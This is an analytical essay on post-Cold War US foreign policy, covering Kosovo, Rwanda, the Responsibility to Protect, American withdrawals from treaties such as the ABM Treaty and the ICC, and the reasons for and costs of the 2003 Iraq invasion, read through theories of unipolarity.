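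Clinton said on the first night of the bombing that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight in Kosovo. Many in NATO expected Milošević to yield within days, but his forces drove about 850,000 Albanians out of Kosovo and killed thousands. Pilots mostly flew high to avoid Serbian missiles, which made it hard to hit the small units doing the killing. Milošević gave in after 78 days, when Russia had stopped supporting him and NATO was openly discussing an invasion. The bombing killed about 500 civilians, and no NATO member lost anyone in combat. The refugees returned.

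Supporters count the Kosovo war as a success because it reversed the expulsions. Critics reply that most of the expulsions came after the bombing started. Serbian forces had been gathering before then, so they already intended to drive people out, but NATO gave them an occasion to do it and offered the victims no protection on the ground.

### How Moscow and Beijing saw the war

Russia could block UN approval of NATO's bombing but could not stop it. Two days after it began, Russia asked the Security Council to demand a halt and lost the vote twelve to three, with only China and Namibia on its side. Both had separatists of their own and feared a precedent. Russian leaders also noticed that NATO, which described itself as a defensive alliance, had attacked a country that had attacked none of its members.

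On 7 May an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The US government said the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and had the wrong location for it. Clinton apologised, and the United States paid compensation. Most Chinese people did not believe such an advanced military could make that mistake. Crowds stoned the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts.

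When the war ended in June, about 200 Russian soldiers drove from Bosnia to the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, and got there before NATO. General Wesley Clark, NATO's American commander, wanted to block the runway against Russian reinforcements. Mike Jackson, the British general on the ground, refused and told him, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria kept Russian transport planes out of their airspace, and Russia settled for a small role in the peacekeeping force.

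Russia and China did little to balance against the United States militarily in the spring of 1999, which fits Wohlforth's expectation that the gap in power was too wide for them to try. But they had learned that a Security Council veto would not protect a friendly state. Putin cited Kosovo in 2014 to justify taking Crimea.

### What decided whether America acted

Fear of American casualties explains US decisions better than the scale of the killing, which explains little because the response was weakest in Rwanda, where the killing was worst. That fear led the United States to end its mission in Somalia and rule out ground combat in the Balkans. It does not explain why the United States refused to support other countries' troops in Rwanda, since Roméo Dallaire, the UN commander there, was asking for vehicles and transport and never asked the Americans for soldiers.

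NATO was the largest reason the United States intervened in Bosnia and Kosovo but not in Rwanda. Bosnia and Kosovo were close to member states, which took in refugees and had troops at risk. By 1995 NATO's failure in Bosnia was damaging its credibility while Clinton was planning to enlarge the alliance. Allies delayed action in Bosnia as long as it endangered their peacekeepers, and then demanded it. In Rwanda, Belgium, the ally with the most soldiers at risk, wanted to leave, and France had armed the government. Clinton said on 7 June 1994 that relief aid was about all he could offer, given his commitments in Korea and Europe and possible new ones in Bosnia and Haiti. He was then days away from deciding whether to reinforce South Korea.

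Bush sent a large force to Somalia even though the country had no importance to NATO. He did so before such missions had gone badly for anyone, when the military thought it could keep the task small. Without a rival, the United States could fight a purely humanitarian war, but it could also easily abandon one, because no other power stood to gain when the Americans left. Beckley's view that the United States became more able to intervene but less inclined to do so fits Rwanda best. Staying out of Rwanda was not restraint, because Washington gave up nothing it wanted there.

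### The Responsibility to Protect

The Security Council had the authority to intervene in Rwanda but did not use it, while NATO intervened in Kosovo without the Council's authorization. An independent commission on Kosovo called the bombing "illegal but legitimate". Secretary-General Kofi Annan, who had run UN peacekeeping in 1994, asked governments how they would respond to another Rwanda or Srebrenica if they considered intervention an unacceptable attack on sovereignty.

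Canada set up a commission in response to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's call for consensus on humanitarian intervention. Mohamed Sahnoun, the former UN envoy to Somalia, was one of its two chairmen. Its December 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, argued that a government's sovereignty includes a duty to protect its people, and that other countries take on that duty when the government fails. It allowed military force only against large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, as a last resort, with proportionate means and a reasonable chance of success.

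World leaders adopted a weaker version of the responsibility to protect at the UN in 2005, saying they were prepared to act "on a case-by-case basis" through the Security Council against genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Russia and China could still veto such action, so the text did not support intervening without the Council's approval, as NATO had in Kosovo. The United States had insisted that it would accept no legal obligation to intervene, so states were not required to stop another genocide like the one in Rwanda. The Council first authorised force against a government on these grounds in Libya in 2011.

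## American withdrawals from treaties and institutions

In 2005 the United States refused to accept a legal duty to stop genocide. Since 1991 it has also stayed out of, or left, many agreements that its closest allies joined, including some that American diplomats had largely written. The United States was rejecting treaties long before 1991, however, and its largest wave of exits came after China had become a serious competitor. This history weakens the common explanation that a country without a rival has no need to bind itself.

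### Refusing, failing to ratify, leaving and ignoring

A government has no obligations under a treaty it never signs, and it is not fully bound by one it has signed until it ratifies. To ratify a treaty, an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Until ratification, a signatory should do nothing to defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it announces that it will not ratify. Members can usually withdraw legally by giving notice, often six months or a year in advance.

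Withdrawing is different from remaining a member and ignoring an obligation. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans on death row by not telling them they could contact their consulates. It ordered a review of each case. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, in 2008 without that review, after the Supreme Court held that the president could not make the state comply.

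The main cases since 1991 were nearly all lawful:

| Agreement or body | What the United States did | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Declined to sign in December 1997 | Refusal to join |
| Nuclear test ban | Signed in 1996; the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 | Failure to ratify |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases | Signed in 1998; Bush rejected it in March 2001 | Failure to ratify |
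| International Criminal Court | Signed on 31 December 2000; announced on 6 May 2002 that it would not ratify | Retracted signature |
| ABM Treaty | Gave notice on 13 December 2001; left on 13 June 2002 | Withdrawal |
| INF Treaty | Left on 2 August 2019 | Withdrawal |
| Open Skies Treaty | Left on 22 November 2020 | Withdrawal |
| Paris Agreement on climate | Left on 4 November 2020; returned on 19 February 2021; left again on 27 January 2026 | Two withdrawals |
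| World Health Organization | Left on 22 January 2026 | Withdrawal |
| 66 international bodies | Trump ordered the exits on 7 January 2026 | Withdrawals and ended funding |
| UN climate convention | Gave notice on 27 February 2026; leaves on 27 February 2027 | Withdrawal |
| UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency | Announced its exit in July 2025; leaves on 31 December 2026 | Withdrawal |

Clinton kept the United States out of the landmine ban mainly because the army relied on mines to defend South Korea. He was the first leader to sign the nuclear test ban, but the Senate voted 48 to 51, short of the 67 votes it needed. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small explosions, or that American laboratories could keep old warheads reliable without tests. The United States still exploded no nuclear weapon for at least 25 years after the vote, following the treaty's main rule without accepting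 it as an obligation. The Kyoto Protocol had no chance of ratification because in July 1997, before negotiators had finished it, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries.

### The exits ordered since January 2025

Trump's memorandum *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, contains the longest official list of withdrawals. It names 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it, ranging from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science, to the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. For the UN bodies, "withdrawal" means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits, so many of these exits do not involve leaving a treaty. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) found the practical effect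 hard to measure because the administration had already been disengaging from some of the 66 bodies.

The most significant withdrawal is from the 1992 climate convention. Just Security pointed out in January that the memorandum's wording left open whether the United States would formally leave it. The United Nations' depositary notice *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7* (2026) settled the question, recording the American notification on 27 February. An earlier notice, the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d* (2025), covers the second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention and is the only country to have announced that it would leave.

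Trump also ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council in February 2025. In September 2026 his administration gave notice that it was leaving a European anti-corruption panel that only Russia and Belarus had left before (ABC News, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, 2026). The list does not include NATO, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank or the World Trade Organization, but it may grow, because the January memorandum describes the review of memberships as unfinished.

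### How the ABM Treaty protected deterrence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they lowered the limit to one site.

Even a modest missile defence can undermine deterrence. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's. A defence that can stop 100 warheads would do little against all 1,000, but it can stop the 100 that survive. The side with the defence might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The other side, fearing this, would build more warheads or prepare to launch at the first warning, which might be false. Both governments reduced these dangers by limiting their defences, which left each open to retaliation.

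George W. Bush thought the reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty no longer applied after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Bush 2001), he argued that the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and the treaty banned a nationwide missile defence against any attacker. Russia had refused Clinton's attempt to amend the treaty, and Putin rejected Bush's proposal that the two countries leave it together.

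The ABM Treaty allowed a member to leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The American notice, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13*, cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Senior Democrats objected, but Bush did not need the Senate's consent to leave. *Senior Senate Democrats Criticize Bush ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (Dannheisser, 2001) reports that Carl Levin, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that Russia might retaliate by leaving other agreements.

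### The mild response of 2001

Putin called the decision mistaken but said on television that it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to get through missile defences. He proposed that each side cut its strategic arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. Bush had already offered 1,700 to 2,200, and the two signed a treaty in May 2002 using Bush's figures. Secretary of State Colin Powell told reporters, "There will be no arms race." China's president, Jiang Zemin, stressed only the importance of keeping arms control going.

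Kofi Annan feared that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could set off an arms race. General Anatoly Kvashnin, the head of Russia's General Staff, said it would give other states more freedom to act and could start a new round of the arms race. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. That treaty, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, was already stalled because Russia's parliament had tied it to American compliance with the ABM Treaty and to related agreements that the US Senate had never approved.

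Withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seemed to have almost no downside for the United States, because Russia was poor, Putin wanted a partnership with Washington, and the Russian arsenal could overwhelm any defence the Americans were planning.

### The weapons Putin announced in 2018

On 1 March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons in his annual address. He asked what Russia's response to American missile defences had been and answered that it had worked intensively on new weapons ever since the "unilateral withdrawal", TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons* reports. Cooper, in *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, counted six systems. Russia also had other reasons to build several of them:

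| System | How it would get past defences | Other reasons to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile | Carries many warheads and can approach over the South Pole | Russia had to replace an ageing Soviet missile built in Ukraine |
| Avangard, a glide vehicle | Manoeuvres at very high speed | Soviet engineers began similar work in the 1980s |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low, with almost unlimited range | Few |
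| Nuclear-powered undersea drone | Travels beneath any missile shield | Few |
| Kinzhal, an air-launched missile | Manoeuvres at high speed | Useful in regional wars; Russia has fired it at Ukraine |
| Laser weapon | Purpose not given | Unknown |

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty does little to explain Russia's Sarmat and Kinzhal missiles. It explains the nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile and Poseidon underwater drone much better, because both are expensive and dangerous, and ordinary missiles could do the same job unless defences could stop them. Avangard is an intermediate case. It grew out of Soviet work done in response to Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield, so fear of American defences was a cause, but that fear predated the withdrawal.

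Putin also had an audience at home. He gave the address 17 days before a presidential election. In *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, Coalson and Schreck (2018) took his unusual greeting to "citizens of Russia" as the first sign of an election-year speech.

The defence that Bush's decision made possible was small. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the ABM Treaty had allowed at a single site, and they had hit their targets in only about half of their tests. Russia could already defeat this system with the roughly 1,500 warheads it had deployed on long-range missiles and bombers, but it developed new weapons in case the United States built a better one. In January 2025 Trump ordered a nationwide shield against all attackers, including Russia and China, with interceptors in space, which the treaty would have banned. His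 order made Russia's worry look more reasonable than it had in 2001.

The treaty had never limited offensive missiles, so Russia could have built all of these weapons even if Bush had stayed in it. Russia would probably still have built Sarmat, Kinzhal and perhaps Avangard, but it might well have dropped the nuclear-powered missile and the drone.

China had more to fear than Russia from a small missile defence. In 2001 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, so few that a limited defence might stop those that survived an American first strike. It has since tested a glide vehicle that flew around the globe, dug hundreds of new missile silos and expanded its arsenal to more than 600 warheads. Chinese officials blame American missile defences. They have a better case than the Russians, but China had been developing mobile long-range missiles since the 1980s,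 and the biggest increase in its arsenal came after 2020, when it was far richer and more worried about a war over Taiwan. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty gave China one more reason to build a larger arsenal, but nobody can say how much smaller the arsenal would otherwise be.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity when their own countries will not. In 1998, 120 governments voted for its founding statute and seven, including the United States, voted against it. The main American objection was that the court can try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, including citizens of countries that never joined. Primacy gave the United States an unusually strong reason to dislike this rule, because its troops operate in more countries than any other state's.

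Clinton signed the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court on the last day it was open for signature, to keep some influence over the court, and advised his successor not to send it to the Senate until American concerns about it were resolved. In May 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that the United States would not ratify it. That August Congress passed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act, which banned most cooperation with the court and threatened to cut off military aid to many of its members. It also let the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free an American held by the court, and critics called it the Hague Invasion Act.

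Washington later used the International Criminal Court when it was convenient. In 2005 the United States let the Security Council refer the killings in Darfur, Sudan, to the court's prosecutor, and in 2011 it voted to refer Libya. Biden ordered officials to share evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine with the court. Russia, like the United States, is not a member, and the court's warrant for Putin relies on a power over citizens of non-member states that Washington rejects when it is applied to Americans.

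Trump sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor in 2020 over an investigation into Americans in Afghanistan, and Biden lifted the sanctions. After the court issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, Trump authorised new ones in February 2025. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) records additions that August that brought the total to about a dozen. On 9 October 2026 the administration sanctioned the court itself and gave Americans six months to end their business with it. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (Lee, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, 2026).

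Van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, reports that the US sanctions will take effect on 7 April 2027 and will also apply to companies that provide services to the court. The court's members have publicly played down the sanctions. Several diplomats said privately that members could clarify the court's power over serving leaders of non-member states, though they were unlikely to agree on reforms soon.

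Five countries announced in the year to September 2026 that they would leave the International Criminal Court. Chad did so four days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership, according to ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026). The military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger gave their own reason, calling the court a tool of imperialism. The United States protected its freedom of action by refusing to join the court, but trying to close it for its 125 members goes much further and requires a kind of power that few other states have.

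### Did the lack of a rival make exit easy?

The ABM Treaty is the best case for the claim that primacy led the United States to leave treaties. Reagan disliked the treaty as much as George W. Bush did, and his officials reinterpreted it to allow more testing, but he never withdrew. Congress and the allies objected, and Moscow could have responded by adding thousands of warheads. Russia could not afford to do that when Bush withdrew. But Clinton faced the same weak Russia and stayed in the treaty, so Soviet decline made withdrawal less risky but does not explain it on its own.

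Earlier cases are stronger evidence against the claim that primacy caused American withdrawals. The Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations in 1920 and did not approve the Genocide Convention of 1948 until 1986. The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and UNESCO in 1984, while the Soviet Union was still a superpower. It also stopped accepting the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice after Nicaragua sued it for backing rebels.

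The Senate's two-thirds rule explains much of this record, including why treaties with majority support fail and why presidents often do not submit them. It does not explain withdrawals, because in practice presidents leave treaties on their own authority, but it makes those withdrawals hard to reverse. Biden was able to rejoin the Paris Agreement within a month of taking office because earlier presidents had treated it as not needing Senate approval. The climate convention did go through the Senate. A lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity thinks a second two-thirds vote would be nearly impossible, although the group believes a future president could rejoin without one.

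Party also matters. Republican presidents ordered every formal withdrawal in the table and the 2018 exit from the Iran agreement. Many Republicans hold that no foreign body should have authority over Americans, even where obeying it would impose no burden. In 2012 the Senate fell five votes short of approving a UN disability rights convention modelled on American law. Most Republicans voted no, although their former colleague Robert Dole, then 89 and in a wheelchair, had come to the chamber to support it. American power had nothing to do with that result. But party is not a full explanation either, since Democrats did not return to the ABM, INF or Open Skies treaties when they had the chance.

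American withdrawals multiplied as China rose, which counts against unipolarity as their main cause. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States left after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, and American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had built many such weapons. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, because Russia was restricting flights over parts of its territory. In these cases, a rival's strength or cheating was a reason to leave. The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern bodies in which no rival's military power is at stake, and a change of president explains them far better.

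### The institutions Washington kept or built

For a time American governments did join and build the kind of institutions that Ikenberry had in mind:

| Institution | American role | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention | Ratified it in 1992 | The United States leaves in February 2027 |
| War crimes tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda | Backed their creation in 1993 and 1994 | They convicted about 150 people; the body that took over their work is among the 66 |
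| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Founding member in 1995 | It has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ratified it in 1997 | The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023 |
| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | Ratified it with Russia; in force from 2011 | It expired in February 2026 |

Ikenberry's argument needs a case in which Washington accepted an outcome it disliked because of a rule, and the WTO dispute over steel comes closest. Bush put tariffs on imported steel in March 2002. WTO appeal judges ruled against them in November 2003, which allowed the European Union to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports. The Europeans chose goods from states that Bush needed in the next election. He lifted the tariffs within a month, more than a year before they were due to expire. The rule mattered because it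 made the retaliation legal and set a date for it. But the European economy was about as large as the American one, so the United States had never been the only leading power in trade. It obeyed where others could hurt it, which is closer to Waltz's view of institutions than to Ikenberry's.

Democrats and Republicans both complained that the appeal judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) exceeded their powers. Obama blocked a judge's reappointment in 2016, Trump blocked all new appointments, and Biden continued the policy. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. The United States is still a WTO member, but a government that loses a dispute can now stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

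## The invasion of Iraq in 2003

George W. Bush invaded Iraq in March 2003 to overthrow Saddam Hussein and remove weapons of mass destruction that, as it turned out, Iraq no longer had. The Security Council had not approved the war, and France, Germany and Russia had campaigned against it. It is the only major war that Monteiro explained as the leading state attacking a small one to keep it from getting nuclear weapons, so much of his theory depends on why Bush went to war.

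### How removing Saddam became American policy

The ceasefire terms of 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under UN inspection, with UN sanctions to stay in place until it did. The inspectors destroyed many weapons, but Iraq had secretly destroyed many others itself in the summer of 1991 and did not produce full records. It also hid a biological weapons programme until 1995. Inspectors could never match the weapons Iraq had made against those it had got rid of, and much of the later argument was about the weapons left unaccounted for.

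In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made Saddam's removal official American policy. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, points out that there was no such law for Iran or North Korea. The inspectors left that December after months of Iraqi obstruction and did not return for almost four years. After they left, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. By then, Stieb argues, Democrats and Republicans largely agreed that containing Saddam was failing. Even so, Clinton did not prepare to invade, and neither did Bush in his first months in office.

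On 11 September 2001 the Islamist group al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but by the end of November Bush had ordered work on a war plan. Historians still disagree about when he decided to invade. Melvyn Leffler, who interviewed many of the officials involved, thinks it was January 2003. Michael Mazarr thinks the administration had committed itself to Saddam's downfall by December 2001. Costigliola, Casler and colleagues debated Leffler's book with him in *Roundtable Review 15-6* (2023), where he acknowledged that Bush never asked his advisers whether invading was a good idea.

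### What officials believed and what inspectors found

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. State Department analysts dissented on the nuclear part. Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, notes that members of Congress had demanded the estimate and that the White House had not asked for it.

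Iraq let inspectors back in that November, as American troops gathered nearby. The United Nations (2003) record of the Security Council meeting on 7 March sets out what they had found less than two weeks before the war. After the invasion an American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched the country and reported in 2004:

| American claim, 2002–03 | Inspectors, by 7 March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
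|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | No evidence or plausible sign of it | The programme ended in 1991 |
| It bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium | No sign that the tubes were for this | The tubes were probably for rockets |
| It sought uranium in Africa | No sign of attempted imports since 1990 | No evidence of attempts after 1991 |
| It had at least 100 tons of chemical agents | A little old mustard agent and some empty munitions, but no full account of past stocks | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991, apart from some old munitions |
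| It made biological weapons in mobile laboratories | No evidence so far | No such laboratories, and no sign of a new programme after 1996 |
| Its missiles could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres | True of one type, which Iraq had begun to destroy | True, and Iraq was designing longer-range ones |

Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led the inspections for everything except nuclear weapons. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) told the Council that his teams could now inspect sites anywhere in Iraq without notice. He said Iraq had become more helpful since late January, though it had not met the Council's demand for immediate cooperation. Only 10 of the 38 people he had asked for private interviews had agreed to his terms. He thought resolving the main remaining questions would take months. In January, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA,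 had asked for a few more months, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003).

The inspectors had therefore come close to ruling out a nuclear programme, but not yet chemical and biological weapons. Saddam was partly to blame. In *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, Dawisha (2013) describes how Saddam destroyed the records along with the weapons and kept his scientists from leaving the country, because he wanted Iran and Israel to think he was still dangerous. American officials took the travel ban as evidence that the weapons existed.

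At the Council meeting, the American and Russian foreign ministers both credited the military build-up with Iraq's improved cooperation. Bush could have kept up the pressure while the inspectors finished. Keeping an army in the Kuwaiti desert through the summer would have been expensive and hard on the troops, but would have cost far less than the war.

### The Security Council and the Turkish parliament

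Bush took the dispute to the UN in September 2002, as his secretary of state, Colin Powell, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had urged. Vice President Dick Cheney had advised against it. On 8 November the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and warned of "serious consequences" if it did not. France, Russia and China voted for it on the understanding that it did not by itself authorise war.

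In February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its chance to disarm. They needed nine of the 15 votes and no veto. France said it would not let the Council authorise the automatic use of force, and Russia and China saw no need for a new resolution. Even without a veto, the sponsors would probably have lost. Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan would not commit themselves, although several of them depended on American aid or trade. On 17 March the sponsors gave up, with only Bulgaria publicly on their side. The inspectors left the next day, and the attack began on 19 March.

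American planners hoped to invade from the north as well as from Kuwait, and asked Turkey to admit about 62,000 troops in return for billions of dollars in aid. Most Turks opposed the war. On 1 March, 264 members of parliament voted for the request, 250 voted against and 19 abstained, leaving it three votes short of the required majority. Ships carrying the US Fourth Infantry Division's equipment were already off the Turkish coast and had to sail around to Kuwait, and the division entered Iraq only after Baghdad had fallen. About 1,000 paratroopers landed in the north in its place.

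Six months passed between Bush's first appeal to the UN and the invasion, but these efforts caused little of the delay, because the army needed most of that time to get into position. Turkey's vote prevented the army from invading from the north as planned. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, later said that this had let many of Saddam's men escape to join the insurgency, though his own decision to invade with a small force probably mattered more.

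Bush spent months seeking UN approval but invaded without it. The loss of legitimacy was expensive. Allies paid about $54 billion of the Gulf War's $61 billion cost in 1991, while American taxpayers paid for nearly everything in 2003. India declined to send a division of peacekeepers in July 2003 because the UN had not asked for them. Britain did send about 45,000 troops, and Germany opposed the war but let American forces use their bases there.

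### Preventive war under uncertainty

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that the invasion was a rational response to Washington's uncertainty about Iraq's weapons programs. If a strong state can see everything a weaker one builds, it can threaten to attack as soon as work on a bomb begins, and the weaker state will not start. If the work can be hidden, the weaker state may try to finish a bomb in secret, and the strong state may attack without proof. War becomes more likely as the strong state's information gets worse, and as the harm it expects from the bomb grows relative to the losses it expects from attacking.

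In a blog post, Debs and Monteiro argued that Washington expected a war with Iraq to do orders of magnitude less harm to the United States than having to deter a nuclear-armed Saddam. If war did a hundredth as much harm, a one per cent chance that Iraq was secretly building a bomb would be enough to justify invading. This reasoning fits the "one per cent doctrine" attributed to Cheney, under which officials treated unlikely but terrible dangers as certain. It also explains why Bush did not attack North Korea, whose artillery would have made a war much more destructive.

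The conclusion depends heavily on the cost of the war, which Bush's budget director put at $50 billion to $60 billion. The real cost was at least 15 times as much. With the other assumptions unchanged, the chance of a secret programme would have had to be at least 15 per cent to support the same conclusion.

Butt asks why a government worried about uncertainty did so little to reduce it. The inspectors made more than 700 visits, but he says American intelligence gave them little beyond a list of three dozen suspected sites, none of which held weapons. Washington also rejected Iraqi offers to let thousands of American troops or FBI agents search the country. By March, the danger most likely to shift the balance of power, a nuclear-armed Iraq, looked much smaller than in the autumn, but Bush did not slow the move to war.

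Debs and Monteiro considered the inspections inconclusive and thought that Saddam could not credibly commit never to restart his programme in secret. But the Security Council's resolutions provided for permanent monitoring, which was meant to detect a secret restart. Their argument explains why officials were afraid in 2002 better than it explains why the United States invaded in March 2003.

### A demonstration of power

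Butt argues that the United States invaded to show its strength. The attacks of September 2001 had damaged its reputation as a power that nobody dared challenge. Defeating the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda, was too easy to restore it. Saddam was defiant, widely hated and militarily weak, so beating him would warn everyone else. On the day of the attacks, Rumsfeld said that the United States needed to bomb something else to prove it was "big and strong". On this view, Saddam could not have saved himself by giving in, because only a war would show American strength. As evidence, Butt quotes the Pentagon official Douglas Feith telling a commander that "we cannot accept surrender".

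Butt goes too far when he treats the weapons mainly as a selling point for the war. American soldiers invaded in protective suits, so their commanders evidently expected chemical attacks. Blair also recalled that when he told Bush there would be no war if Saddam complied with the inspectors, Bush agreed. But the political scientist James Lebovic, one of Leffler's reviewers, asked why officials made securing the weapons such a low priority once the invasion began. Officials may have believed Iraq had the weapons and still gone to war mainly for other reasons.

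### Fear, power and hubris

Leffler thinks three things combined to cause the invasion. Bush and his advisers were afraid of a second attack, possibly with weapons from Iraq. They had enormous military power, and the quick defeat of the Taliban had increased their confidence in it. They also assumed that Iraqis would welcome freedom and that a stable government would follow. Leffler thinks the threat was Bush's motive, and that his goal of a more democratic Iraq shaped the occupation more than the decision to invade.

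Leffler's critics object that he relies on interviews with people who have reputations to protect. He answers that written records from the time support their main claims and that his book criticises them sharply. A more serious weakness is that an explanation with three broad causes can fit almost any evidence. Yet of the three explanations, only his accounts for how little planning went into the occupation, because it holds that fear made the war seem urgent and overconfidence made it seem easy.

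### Whether Al Gore would have invaded

Al Gore, Clinton's vice president, narrowly lost the 2000 election to Bush. Harvey (2012), in *President Al Gore and the 2003 Iraq War*, argues that Gore would have ended up in the same war. In Harvey's account, any president after September 2001 would have wanted inspectors back in Iraq, and only a threat of force could get them there. Making that threat meant asking Congress for authority, sending troops and going to the UN. Once the troops were in place, backing down would have damaged American credibility. Gore had said in 2000 that Clinton's administration aimed "to see Saddam Hussein gone", and most of his likely advisers agreed.

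Saunders (2013) objected that Gore took the difficulty of rebuilding a country more seriously than Bush did, which might have kept him from invading Iraq. Richard Ned Lebow, another reviewer, doubted that politicians' speeches predict what they would do in office, and argued that Bush's officials had created much of the public concern about Iraq. In *Author's Response to H-Diplo* (2012), Harvey replied that three administrations had described Iraq as a serious threat and that nobody could find statements suggesting Gore would have avoided war. But in September 2002 Gore warned in a speech that attacking Iraq could damage the fight against al-Qaeda.

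Harvey's case is persuasive up to the return of the inspectors but much weaker for March 2003, when they were reporting progress and asking for months more. A president who wanted only disarmament could have accepted that progress as success.

### Whether the war needed a unipolar world

Stieb reports that scholars who stress security and those who stress American dominance agree that the end of the Cold War was an essential precondition for the invasion. Iraq had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972 and lay only a few hundred kilometres from its border. A strong Soviet government would have had strong reasons to keep an American army out of Baghdad. Of the American wars since 1991, this is the clearest example of the United States using force more freely because it had lost its rival.

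The explanations depend on unipolarity to different degrees. Debs and Monteiro's argument requires that the United States expected an easy war, which it would not have expected if Iraq had had a powerful protector. Leffler describes both fear, which could have arisen under any balance of power, and confidence, which could hardly have. Butt's argument requires a state with a reputation for dominance to defend, but that state need not be the only great power. His historical parallel is Britain's attack on the Zulus in 1879, when Britain dominated southern Africa but had several rivals in Europe. Harvey says less about the distribution of power, but Bruce Gilley, in a review quoted by Cambridge University Press, concludes that if Bush is set aside as an explanation, American unipolarity and the 2001 attacks remain as the main causes.

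Unipolarity alone cannot have caused the invasion, since the United States had the same freedom to act for ten years before 2001 and did not invade Iraq. This supports Wohlforth's view that unipolarity made such wars possible but not inevitable.

### What the war cost

Baghdad fell on 9 April 2003. Fewer than 150 Americans had died in the war by the end of that month, but nearly 4,500 had died by the time US troops left in December 2011.

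Estimates of Iraqi deaths vary widely because they count different things. Iraq Body Count, which records deaths reported in the media and by officials, has documented roughly 200,000 violent civilian deaths since the invasion and must have missed others. A household survey by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization estimated 151,000 violent deaths by June 2006 (range 104,000 to 223,000). A survey published in *The Lancet* estimated about 655,000 deaths above the normal rate over nearly the same period, but many specialists doubt its methods. A 2013 study estimated about 460,000 deaths above the normal rate by 2011, with a very wide margin of error.

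The Congressional Research Service counted $815 billion in war spending on Iraq by 2014. Brown University's Costs of War project, which also includes interest, veterans' care and the later fighting in Syria, estimated the cost at about $1.8 trillion by 2023, and at $2.9 trillion when veterans' care up to 2050 is included.

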